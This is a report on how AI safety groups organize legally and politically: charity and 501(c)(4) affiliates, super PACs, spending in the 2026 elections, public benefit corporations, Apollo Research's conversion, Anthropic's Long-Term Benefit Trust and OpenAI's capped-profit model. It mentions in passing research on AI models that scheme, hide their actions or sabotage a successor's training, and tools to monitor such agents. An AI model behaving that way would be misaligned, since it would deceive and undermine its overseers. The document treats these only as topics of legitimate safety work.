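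The other case, from 2024, concerned Memorial Hermann, a health care organization whose work mainly benefited doctors and insurers. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a single substantial purpose outside social welfare rules out the exemption. The case didn't involve elections, but if courts applied the same reasoning to election work, a group that spent 25% of its budget on candidates could lose its exemption, because a quarter is easily "substantial" even if it isn't "primary".

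A cautious 501(c)(4) advocacy group can keep its own election spending well below 40% and ask donors who care about elections to give directly to a super PAC. If the group instead took those donations and granted them to the super PAC, the grant would count as the group's own election work.

### Sharing staff and costs with a charity

The charity and its affiliate must be separate in practice as well as on paper. Each needs its own board, bank account and records. The same people can sit on both boards, but the minutes should show which organization made each decision. The charity must not pay for anything it couldn't lawfully do itself, so the two normally sign a cost-sharing agreement under which the affiliate pays its share of staff time and overhead.

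Tuck and colleagues advise groups to separate lobbying and political work from their other programs and to record that work as it happens, using time sheets for shared staff. Suppose a charity spends $12,000 a month on a policy analyst's pay and benefits and $3,000 on her share of rent, software and administration. In March she works 160 hours, including 10 hours of training and staff meetings that benefit both organizations. Dividing the $15,000 total by the other 150 hours gives a rate of $100 an hour.

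| Work in March | Hours | Cost | Who pays | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced study of AI accidents | 90 | $9,000 | Charity | Research |
| Emails asking Senate staff to support a bill | 10 | $1,000 | Charity | Direct lobbying, within its allowance |
| Campaign asking the public to call senators | 40 | $4,000 | Affiliate | Lobbying, with no limit |
| Endorsements of candidates | 10 | $1,000 | Affiliate | Election work |

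The affiliate owes the charity $5,000 for the month. If it never paid, the charity would have spent $4,000 on grassroots lobbying and $1,000 on election work, and charities may not spend any money on election work. It is safer for the affiliate to pay for election work in advance, or to employ the people who do it, because a charity that waits for repayment is in effect lending money to a campaign.

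A charity can also make grants to its affiliate, but it should restrict them to charitable uses. Under the 501(h) rules, an unrestricted grant counts as grassroots lobbying up to the amount the affiliate spends on grassroots lobbying, and then as direct lobbying. If a $10 million charity gave $300,000 to an affiliate that spent $500,000 asking people to call Congress, the whole grant would count as grassroots lobbying and exceed the charity's $162,500 limit. The affiliate might also spend unrestricted money on candidates, which would endanger the charity's exemption.

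The simplest arrangement for websites is two sites that each state clearly which organization runs them. A link from the charity's site to the affiliate's home page is usually a small risk, but a link straight to a page of endorsements could look like an endorsement by the charity. Donation pages should also be separate, and the affiliate's must usually say that gifts aren't deductible. The affiliate should pay the market price for the charity's mailing list.

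### Where a super PAC fits

A super PAC can buy ads for or against candidates but can't give them money or coordinate its spending with them. It reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes their names. A charity can't fund a super PAC, but a 501(c)(4) can, and the super PAC then lists the 501(c)(4) as the donor without naming the people who funded the 501(c)(4).

Each vehicle opens up some sources of money and closes off others.

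| Vehicle | Donors it gains | Donors it loses | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Foundations, donor-advised funds and people who want a deduction | Those who want to pay for elections or heavy lobbying | Generally not |
| 501(c)(4) | People and companies that want to fund lobbying | Those who need a deduction; most foundation money, except for restricted charitable projects | Generally not, unless they gave to pay for election ads |
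| Super PAC | People, companies, unions and 501(c)(4)s, in any amount | Charities, foundations, foreign nationals, federal contractors and people who want privacy | Yes |

Taxes on shares matter to donors who work at AI companies. Suppose again that an employee's shares cost $10,000 and are now worth $1 million. Giving them to a 501(c)(4) brings no deduction, unlike giving them to a public charity, but the employee still owes no tax on the gain. If the employee gives the shares to a super PAC instead, the employee owes tax on the $990,000 gain, as if they had sold the shares.

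Publicity can cost a super PAC money as well. Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports lighter regulation of AI, and its early donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and SB 1047

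In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's 501(c)(4) affiliate, the Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps develop a bill and promotes it to legislators. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

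Most of a sponsor's work is direct lobbying. A charity with a $10 million budget could have paid for some of it within a $650,000 allowance, so the law didn't strictly require a second organization. But a 501(c)(4) was more useful late in the campaign, because asking Californians to write to the governor about the bill is grassroots lobbying, which the law limits most tightly for charities.

The structure didn't protect the group from questions about private interests. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, had co-founded the AI safety company Gray Swan, and critics said the bill could bring it customers. He gave up his stake during the campaign. Rules for dividing costs between a charity and its affiliate wouldn't have addressed that conflict, because it involved a third organization.

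### The Center for AI Policy's shortage of money

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) in Washington that tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In May 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a public appeal that it had been unable to raise enough money from the field's usual donors to keep operating. In later posts, he argued that those donors put too much into research and too little into advocacy. The group shut down later that year.

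The group's legal form probably made fundraising harder. Donors couldn't deduct their gifts, and a private foundation could have paid only for work that involved no lobbying, which was not the group's purpose. But the largest funder in the field already had access to a 501(c)(4) that could pay for lobbying, so legal form can't be the whole explanation. Green-Lowe blamed the funders' priorities. The funders may have thought that other groups would use the money better, and his account can't rule that out because it gives only one side of the dispute.

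### Public First Action and Anthropic's $40 million

Public First Action has the same legal form as the Center for AI Policy and had far more money a year later. It supports AI safeguards and works with both parties. By the end of June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). It has ties to three political committees: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a bipartisan one. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

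Its best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". However, the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for candidates.

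Anthropic's condition restricts how its own money is used, but it limits the recipient's election spending less than it seems to, because restricted money frees up other money. A restricted donation can even raise the ceiling on election work. Suppose a 501(c)(4) has $60 million from other donors and follows the 40% guideline, so it can spend $24 million on elections. If a company adds $40 million for policy work only, the budget grows to $100 million and the ceiling rises to $40 million, all of which can come from the other donors. The group can then spend $16 million more on election ads without using any of the company's money for them.

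People connected to Anthropic also fund the super PAC network directly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Critics think Anthropic is pursuing its own interests. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White says the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's gifts as industry money alongside those of OpenAI's executives and investors, although the two sides want different laws.

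Public First Action's organizers attribute their fundraising to a backlash against super PACs that attack supporters of AI regulation, which would mean that many donors have their own reasons to give. Anthropic's first gift was a quarter of the June total, though its second would have raised its share to about 40% if no one else had given in between. The group doesn't have to disclose its donors (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so outsiders can't check how broad the rest of its support is.

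A wide donor base would make Public First Action less dependent on Anthropic, but it wouldn't show that the group is willing to oppose the company. Anthropic calls for mandatory testing, outside evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that Anthropic controls the group. The group would better show its independence by publicly opposing Anthropic on a bill.

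### Spending and results in the 2026 elections

Reported totals for AI money in the 2026 elections differ in what they measure. Curi reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, gives $44.4 million for super PACs that favor regulation. That figure counts only independent expenditures, meaning money spent on candidates without coordinating with them. It leaves out individuals' gifts to campaigns, which may help explain why it is smaller than Curi's earlier total.

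| Total | What it measures | As of |
|---|---|---|
| $48m (Curi) | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors | Mid-October |
| $44.4m (Gage) | Independent expenditures by safety and "AI populist" super PACs | November 6 |
| $27.9m (Gage) | Independent expenditures by super PACs that favor lighter regulation | November 6 |
| $50.7m (Sledge) | Primary spending by the Public First and Leading the Future networks combined | Late October |
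| Over $180m (Campaign Legal Center) | Donations, much of them unspent, from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides | Late September |

Sources also label these groups differently. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) by mid-October. Curi calls it an AI safety group, while Gage puts it among the AI populists, who worry mainly about who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a liability for candidates.

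The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where the two big networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who favors AI regulation. Bores lost, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future gained little from the result.

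In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats backed by the Public First network won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is going to Congress, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates and Tomorrow Together, another populist group, opposed six. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the two groups opposed ten people in total, all of whom lost.

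Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave. Public First's results, with Democrats winning and Republicans losing, also look much as they would have without its spending. The exception among the populists' targets is Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost his Los Angeles seat. A Democratic wave can't easily explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show that the ads caused it.

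### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Advocacy groups that oppose a company's interests can be drawn into its lawsuits. In 2025, while fighting a suit by Elon Musk over its plan to convert into a more conventional company, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the subpoenas too broad and said they looked like intimidation.

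One was Encode, an AI safety nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 1047 and then for SB 53, California's later transparency law. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes how OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi quotes a press report that OpenAI wanted documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and any messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed.

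OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to silence anyone. According to The Decoder, he said Encode had sided with Musk early on and OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard, and that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 without opposing it.

Kwon's explanation is somewhat convincing when applied to Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. It would be much less convincing for a critic that had taken no part in the lawsuit, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a separate subpoena for Encode's lawyer.

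In August 2025 a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any involvement by Meta (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling weakened the reason for asking Encode about Zuckerberg at that stage, but it didn't decide whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were proper.

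A subpoena can seriously burden a small group even if a court later narrows it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a process server came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Tax status offers little protection, because the rules that keep donors' names off a public tax return don't stop the other side in a lawsuit from asking for them. A group can still object in court.

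### Political pressure and tax status in 2026

Trump administration officials openly attacked the AI safety movement in September 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and that the president called fears of AI a hoax. According to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House, linking Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism and accusing the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline". The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned the independence of groups that Anthropic's allies fund.

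These attacks weren't tax enforcement. *Congressional Investigations*, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's tracker of congressional investigations of nonprofits, doesn't name an AI safety group as a target in its entries from late March to October 2026. The inquiries that concern AI are mostly about alleged Chinese influence on opponents of data centers. In September, for example, two House committees asked the IRS to investigate whether certain nonprofits had broken the terms of their tax exemptions by spreading disinformation about data centers.

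In July, six House members asked the Justice Department to examine whether groups that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Many AI safety groups work on export controls for chips, so one with a foreign funder might have to answer questions. However, the letter objects to campaigns against export controls, and most of those groups support the controls. One signer, Nathaniel Moran, also co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, so the request wasn't simply an attack on AI safety.

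Other nonprofits have faced more direct action. *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups* (Walker, 2026) ties those investigations to a directive from the president. In September, senators wrote to the Treasury about a press report that officials were planning to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations. The senators pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

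An AI safety charity with an active affiliate could face an inquiry like the one the House Oversight Committee opened in June 2026 into the State Democracy Defenders Fund. The committee said it was concerned that the fund had lobbied more than the law allows a charity to, and asked for its internal policies and its communications with other groups. A charity in that position would need its time sheets, cost-sharing agreement and proof of payment to show which organization did the lobbying.

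## Forming a company or converting a charity into one

Charities need time sheets and cost-sharing agreements because their money comes with tax benefits. A company gives up those benefits but can lobby freely, sell shares and keep its results private. Its donors generally get no deduction, and its investors expect a return. Apollo Research accepted this tradeoff in January 2026, when it left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation (PBC).

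### Choosing between an LLC and a PBC

An ordinary LLC suits a few evaluators who sell their time to clients and don't need outside capital. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* points out that an LLC's owners can modify or eliminate the fiduciary duties of care and loyalty that managers normally owe. The owners could use this freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but they could also reverse that decision later.

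A charity can't bring investors into an LLC and remain its sole owner. A charity that wants outside capital for a product therefore usually sets up a corporation, which can be a PBC, and keeps some of the shares.

The table compares the options for a business that makes a $500,000 profit from monitoring software.

| | Ordinary LLC | LLC owned by one charity | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can own it | People, companies or funds | The charity alone | Anyone who buys shares, including a charity |
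| Federal income tax on the profit | The owners owe it, even if the LLC keeps the money | None if the work furthers the charity's purpose; about $105,000 if it doesn't | $105,000 |
| Whom the managers must serve | Whoever the operating agreement specifies | The charity and its purposes | Shareholders, people the company affects and a stated public benefit |
| Lobbying | No cap, but no deduction | Counts toward the charity's limit | No cap, but no deduction |

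Tax law doesn't cap a company's lobbying, but the company can't deduct the cost as a business expense. If a profitable PBC spends $100,000 on lobbying, it pays $21,000 more in tax than if it had spent the money on ordinary salaries. A startup that is losing money owes no income tax, so the rule costs it little at first.

The rule for companies also covers some work that wouldn't count as lobbying if a charity did it, such as pressing the president or cabinet members for an executive order.

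### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

Directors of a Delaware PBC must weigh shareholders' returns, the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law doesn't set how much weight each should get. Under the Delaware Code, a director's decision meets this duty if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

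Suppose a public benefit corporation invents an inexpensive way to detect when an AI agent is hiding its actions. Its board might publish the method because every developer needs it, or keep it secret and sell it to fund more safety research. Either decision would probably be lawful.

Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so only shareholders can challenge either decision. They need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, so an investor would need about 24,100 shares to qualify. Without the $2 million alternative, the investor would need 2% of the company, which would have cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic expected.

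Such a case would still be hard to win. If the directors had no conflict of interest, failing to balance the interests properly doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore protect them from paying damages for it.

A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report covers the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about how well the company has done and an overall assessment. Because the board chooses the objectives and standards, it largely decides how the company is judged. A company that evaluates AI models could set a goal of testing ten a year and report success without mentioning that it published none of the results. Founders who want more accountability can use the charter or bylaws to require the company to report publicly every year and measure its progress against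 an outside standard.

Weiss doubts that safety-minded founders need a special legal form. Directors of an ordinary corporation can spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will pay off for shareholders in the long term, and courts rarely second-guess them. Founders who want a stronger guarantee can write a veto for a particular shareholder into an ordinary company's charter.

The form may matter more when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have weighed the effect on the public.

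Delaware courts have allowed even ordinary boards to reject high offers in favor of a long-term plan. But once an ordinary board decides to sell control for cash, it generally has to seek the best price. A PBC's board could accept a lower bid from a buyer that promised to keep publishing safety research.

### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo tests AI models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. It expected demand for this work to keep growing and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also wanted to become much larger and help create a market for AI safety products.

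Charity law partly supports the argument about demand, because a charity that mainly ran existing tests for AI companies could lose its tax exemption. However, METR evaluates advanced models as a charity, so an organization doesn't need to be a company just to do evaluations. Apollo's plan to build software seems to be the stronger reason for being a company, since a software business has to pay engineers long before customers pay for the product.

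As a company, Apollo Research first bought the nonprofit side's intellectual property at the independently assessed price, then raised a seed round, a startup's first large sale of shares. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The investors offered more money than Apollo accepted. Apollo's announcement gives neither the amount raised nor the share of the company sold, so outsiders can't tell from it how much influence the investors gained.

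To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders. Their mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress.

The board started with three seats, so Kokotajlo can be outvoted two to one. If it grows to five, mission directors will hold one of the five seats until Apollo adds the sixth. An independent director can still ask awkward questions, see internal documents and resign publicly. The protection this gives also depends on who can remove a mission director, which the announcement doesn't cover. Apollo said it was still developing the governance structure that includes these seats.

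Apollo set up a separate product team, which started with tools to monitor and control AI coding agents. Apollo planned to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using agents, and later to a broader market. The research staff would continue to evaluate models and work with AI companies.

Philanthropy would still pay for some of Apollo's governance work and research. Apollo could use its revenue from customers for lobbying, which foundation grants can't fund.

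Grants to a company with shareholders also raise a question of fairness. If a donor pays for a study and Apollo's product team turns the results into software, the company's investors share the profit. A donor could reduce this problem by paying only for work that Apollo agrees to publish, so that competitors can use it too.

### Why charitable assets need a fair price

Donors gave money to the charity for a public purpose, and many took a tax deduction. State law generally requires the charity's assets to keep serving charitable purposes, and the attorney general can sue if they don't. Selling an asset at a fair price satisfies this rule because the money replaces the asset, but selling it at a discount moves some of the donors' money to the buyer's owners.

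Suppose a charity has spent $3 million of donations on evaluation software that is now worth $2 million. Its founders start a company, which buys the software for $200,000. If the founders control both organizations, the $1.8 million difference is an improper benefit to insiders. The tax on it would be 25%, or $450,000, plus another $3.6 million if nobody corrected the transaction in time.

A charity can protect itself by having the deal approved by board members who have no stake in it. If they rely on proper evidence of the price, such as an independent valuation, and promptly record their reasons, the IRS presumes that the price is fair unless it has evidence to the contrary. The seller of a sponsored project is often its sponsor.

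Founders can't avoid the sale by merging the two organizations, because Delaware doesn't allow a nonprofit corporation without shares, the usual kind, to merge with a PBC.

A fair valuation can still leave donors feeling that they have subsidized investors. Published papers are free for anyone to use, so the price mostly reflects unpublished code, data and the name. The staff's expertise and relationships with AI companies may be worth much more, but the charity can't sell those. Donations helped build that expertise, and the new company gets much of the benefit by hiring the same people. Apollo's donors at least had some warning of the change.

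### Luthien and Elicit

Luthien, a small group building safety tools for AI coding agents, converted at a much earlier stage. It had joined the January to April 2026 session of Seldon Lab, a San Francisco startup program that accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien also found that grants arrived too slowly for a fast-moving market, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible.

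Luthien says it didn't need to transfer any intellectual property, because the founders had assigned their work directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. This avoids a purchase from the nonprofit only if the nonprofit never owned the work. Founders who write code as a charity's employees, or under a grant agreement that gives the charity ownership, can't later assign it to their own company. Luthien contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with their grants case by case.

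Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a "mission guardian" director, but the company has postponed the appointment and set no deadline. In the meantime, the founders' shares carry seven votes each. If every other share carries one vote, the founders can keep a majority of the votes with just over 12.5% of the shares. Their voting control protects the mission from investors but not from the founders, although both founders have signed pledges to uphold it.

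An earlier case is Elicit, an AI tool that helps researchers find and summarize papers. Ought, a nonprofit lab that studied how to make AI systems' reasoning easier to check, developed Elicit and spun it off as a PBC in 2023. Elicit raised $9 million in a seed round led by the same venture firm that later led Apollo's. Ought had already turned much of its attention to the product as a nonprofit, so investors can't have caused that shift, but becoming a company made the product easier to fund.

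### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has gone much further than Apollo in separating control from investment. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the Trust's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the Trust would hold special Class T shares with the power to elect a growing number of directors. By February 2026 that number had reached four out of seven.

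The Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) explains that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board.

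When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it added a new form of control by giving its seven founders a single share, held through an LLC, that carries a majority of the general shareholder vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that proposed the share sale, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
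| A | Public investors | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | The founders' LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the three directors the Trust doesn't choose, so they can fill those seats even if every other shareholder objects. Selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce that percentage. If most of the founders still involved can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

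According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, so they can't order it to delay a model. They can appoint directors who might order a delay, and remove directors who don't. Before the IPO, Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The Trust has a majority on the board only when all four of its seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of them became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, generally able to break a tie. Under the new rules, one of the Trust's seats also needs an additional approval, without which the Trust would have only three of the seven seats.

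### How the Trust's powers can change

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an experiment that shareholders could alter. According to the Future of Life Institute, changing it would require a large majority of shareholders, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Critics saw this as a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that made a similar point about investors' power to end the arrangement but still considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

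These claims have been hard to check because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. loops found that the pre-IPO charter allowed the Trust's special shares to become ordinary shares only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. Any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the private agreement. The Trust's terms were still undisclosed in late October, days before the filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report.

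*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. If so, the structure protects Anthropic's mission well against outside shareholders who want higher profits, but less well against a founding team that changes its mind. Many employees own stock, so they have a financial reason to side with the founders if the Trust tries to delay a profitable model. They might still side with the Trust if they thought the model was dangerous.

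The filing also provides that once most of the founders have left and their special voting shares are gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly. If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Trust's shares, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions give directors wide discretion, so they would be a weak substitute for trustees who care about the mission.

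### Weiss's case against relying on structure

Weiss calls these arrangements "aligned structuring" and argues that policymakers shouldn't treat them as proof that a company will act in the public interest. Some change who controls the company, some limit investors' profits, as OpenAI's once did, and some use an unusual legal entity. Weiss thinks each has serious weaknesses.

The main problem with giving control to outsiders is that a company depends on more than its board. Investors can refuse to invest more, suppliers can withhold computing power, and founders can threaten to leave. Even trustees who care only about the public might give in if the company would otherwise fail.

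Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, separate from any shares they own. There is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic, but the trustees would have to consider how delaying a model for a long time would affect the company's ability to pay its bills.

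Weiss also questions whether outsiders would make better decisions, since they know less about the technology than the founders do, and a well-meaning director can miss a danger. Mowshowitz similarly sees Anthropic's Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Apollo's choice of Kokotajlo partly addresses this objection, because he has worked on AI safety for years.

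Unusual structures can also put off investors and staff. Weiss thinks most startups can't withstand this, though a few in high demand can. Apollo's oversubscribed round suggests that two mission seats didn't put off its investors, though a board with an outsider majority might have.

The argument is a persuasive reason not to trust a structure just because of its label, but a weaker reason not to try one. An ordinary startup faces the same pressure from investors and suppliers, and no one on its board has the job of resisting it.

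### Do investors pull research toward products?

A venture fund needs some of its companies to grow enormously, because many of the others will fail. If a fund buys 20% of a safety startup for $5 million, the whole company is worth $25 million, and the fund may hope that value reaches $250 million or more. To grow that much, the company needs a product that many customers will buy, not just published papers, so its best engineers are likely to end up working on the product.

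This pressure affects some research topics more than others. Thousands of companies might pay to monitor their coding agents, but few would pay to learn whether a model might sabotage the training of its successor. Researchers could gradually drop the work on sabotage without anyone ordering them to, because monitoring brings in revenue and new staff.

One argument for forming a company is that revenue can pay for research that donors won't. A startup that earned $10 million a year and put 20% of it into research would have $2 million a year without applying for grants. Researchers can also learn from customers how AI agents fail in real use. Staying a nonprofit doesn't let researchers study whatever they like either, because charities depend on funders who have their own preferences.

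Both arguments are plausible, and which one applies may depend on timing. A young company usually spends investors' money for years before it makes a profit. During that time, the product competes with research for staff and management attention but doesn't yet fund any research.

Apollo's record is too short to settle the question, but it gives some early evidence. The table draws mainly on Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, which lists the group's work year by year.

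| Type of work | 2023–2025, before conversion | 2026, after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tested OpenAI's o1 before release; ran evaluations for all major AI companies | Began a four-month pilot inside OpenAI |
| Research | Published early evidence that advanced models can scheme; studied ways to reduce scheming with OpenAI | Working on how to predict and prevent scheming |
| Policy | Advised the British government; published an analysis of the risks of AI use inside AI companies | Testified to the US Senate; advising governments on loss of control |
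| Products | None listed | Building a tool to monitor AI agents |

Apollo added a product without dropping any of its main areas of work, according to its own list of projects. It also continued to take public positions on policy, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the Senate in September 2026. But most of the earlier projects on the list are finished, while several of those for 2026 are still in progress. The list also doesn't show how many papers Apollo published or how many staff worked in each area. It would be more informative to see what Apollo cut if the product sold badly and money ran short.

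Goodfire, a PBC that studies the internal workings of AI models, has taken much more investment. It had raised more than $200 million by February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion. Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire, which creates a possible conflict of interest now that Goodfire also assesses the internal workings of OpenAI's models.

Goodfire has reportedly refused to be acquired by OpenAI. A sale might have given its researchers better access to OpenAI's models, but it would have ended their independence from the company they now assess. As a PBC, Goodfire could lawfully consider how losing that independence would harm the public. Its investors will eventually want to sell their shares, and a stock market listing would let them do so without handing the company to an AI developer.

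## Capping investors' returns under a nonprofit: OpenAI

Apollo Research and Anthropic limit who controls them but don't cap their investors' returns. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI limited control and also capped how much its investors could earn.

### Why a charity created a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The 2020 version of its certificate of incorporation, quoted in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *OpenAI*, gives its purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The certificate also bars any private person from profiting from the nonprofit's income or assets.

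OpenAI's backers had announced pledges of $1 billion, but the charity received about $130 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, and they were competing for researchers with companies that offered stock. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to offer investors or staff.

OpenAI created the capped-profit company to raise money from investors without giving them control. The nonprofit's board managed the company through a subsidiary. Investors couldn't elect or remove the directors, who owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission. The company's operating agreement put that mission ahead of profit and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Most directors had to have no financial stake in the company, and only those directors could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

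The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and any further return went to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, who took less risk. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Its license covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

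### What the nonprofit stood to earn

Suppose investors' capped claims total $200 billion, and investors collect all of it before the nonprofit gets anything. The table compares this arrangement with the fixed 26% stake the nonprofit received when OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $150bn | $0 | $39bn |
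| $270bn | $70bn | $70bn |
| $500bn | $300bn | $130bn |
| $1tn | $800bn | $260bn |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount when the company is worth about $270 billion, because the value above $200 billion is then 26% of the total. Below that point the nonprofit does better with the fixed stake. Above it, the nonprofit does better with the cap, by a margin that grows with the company's value.

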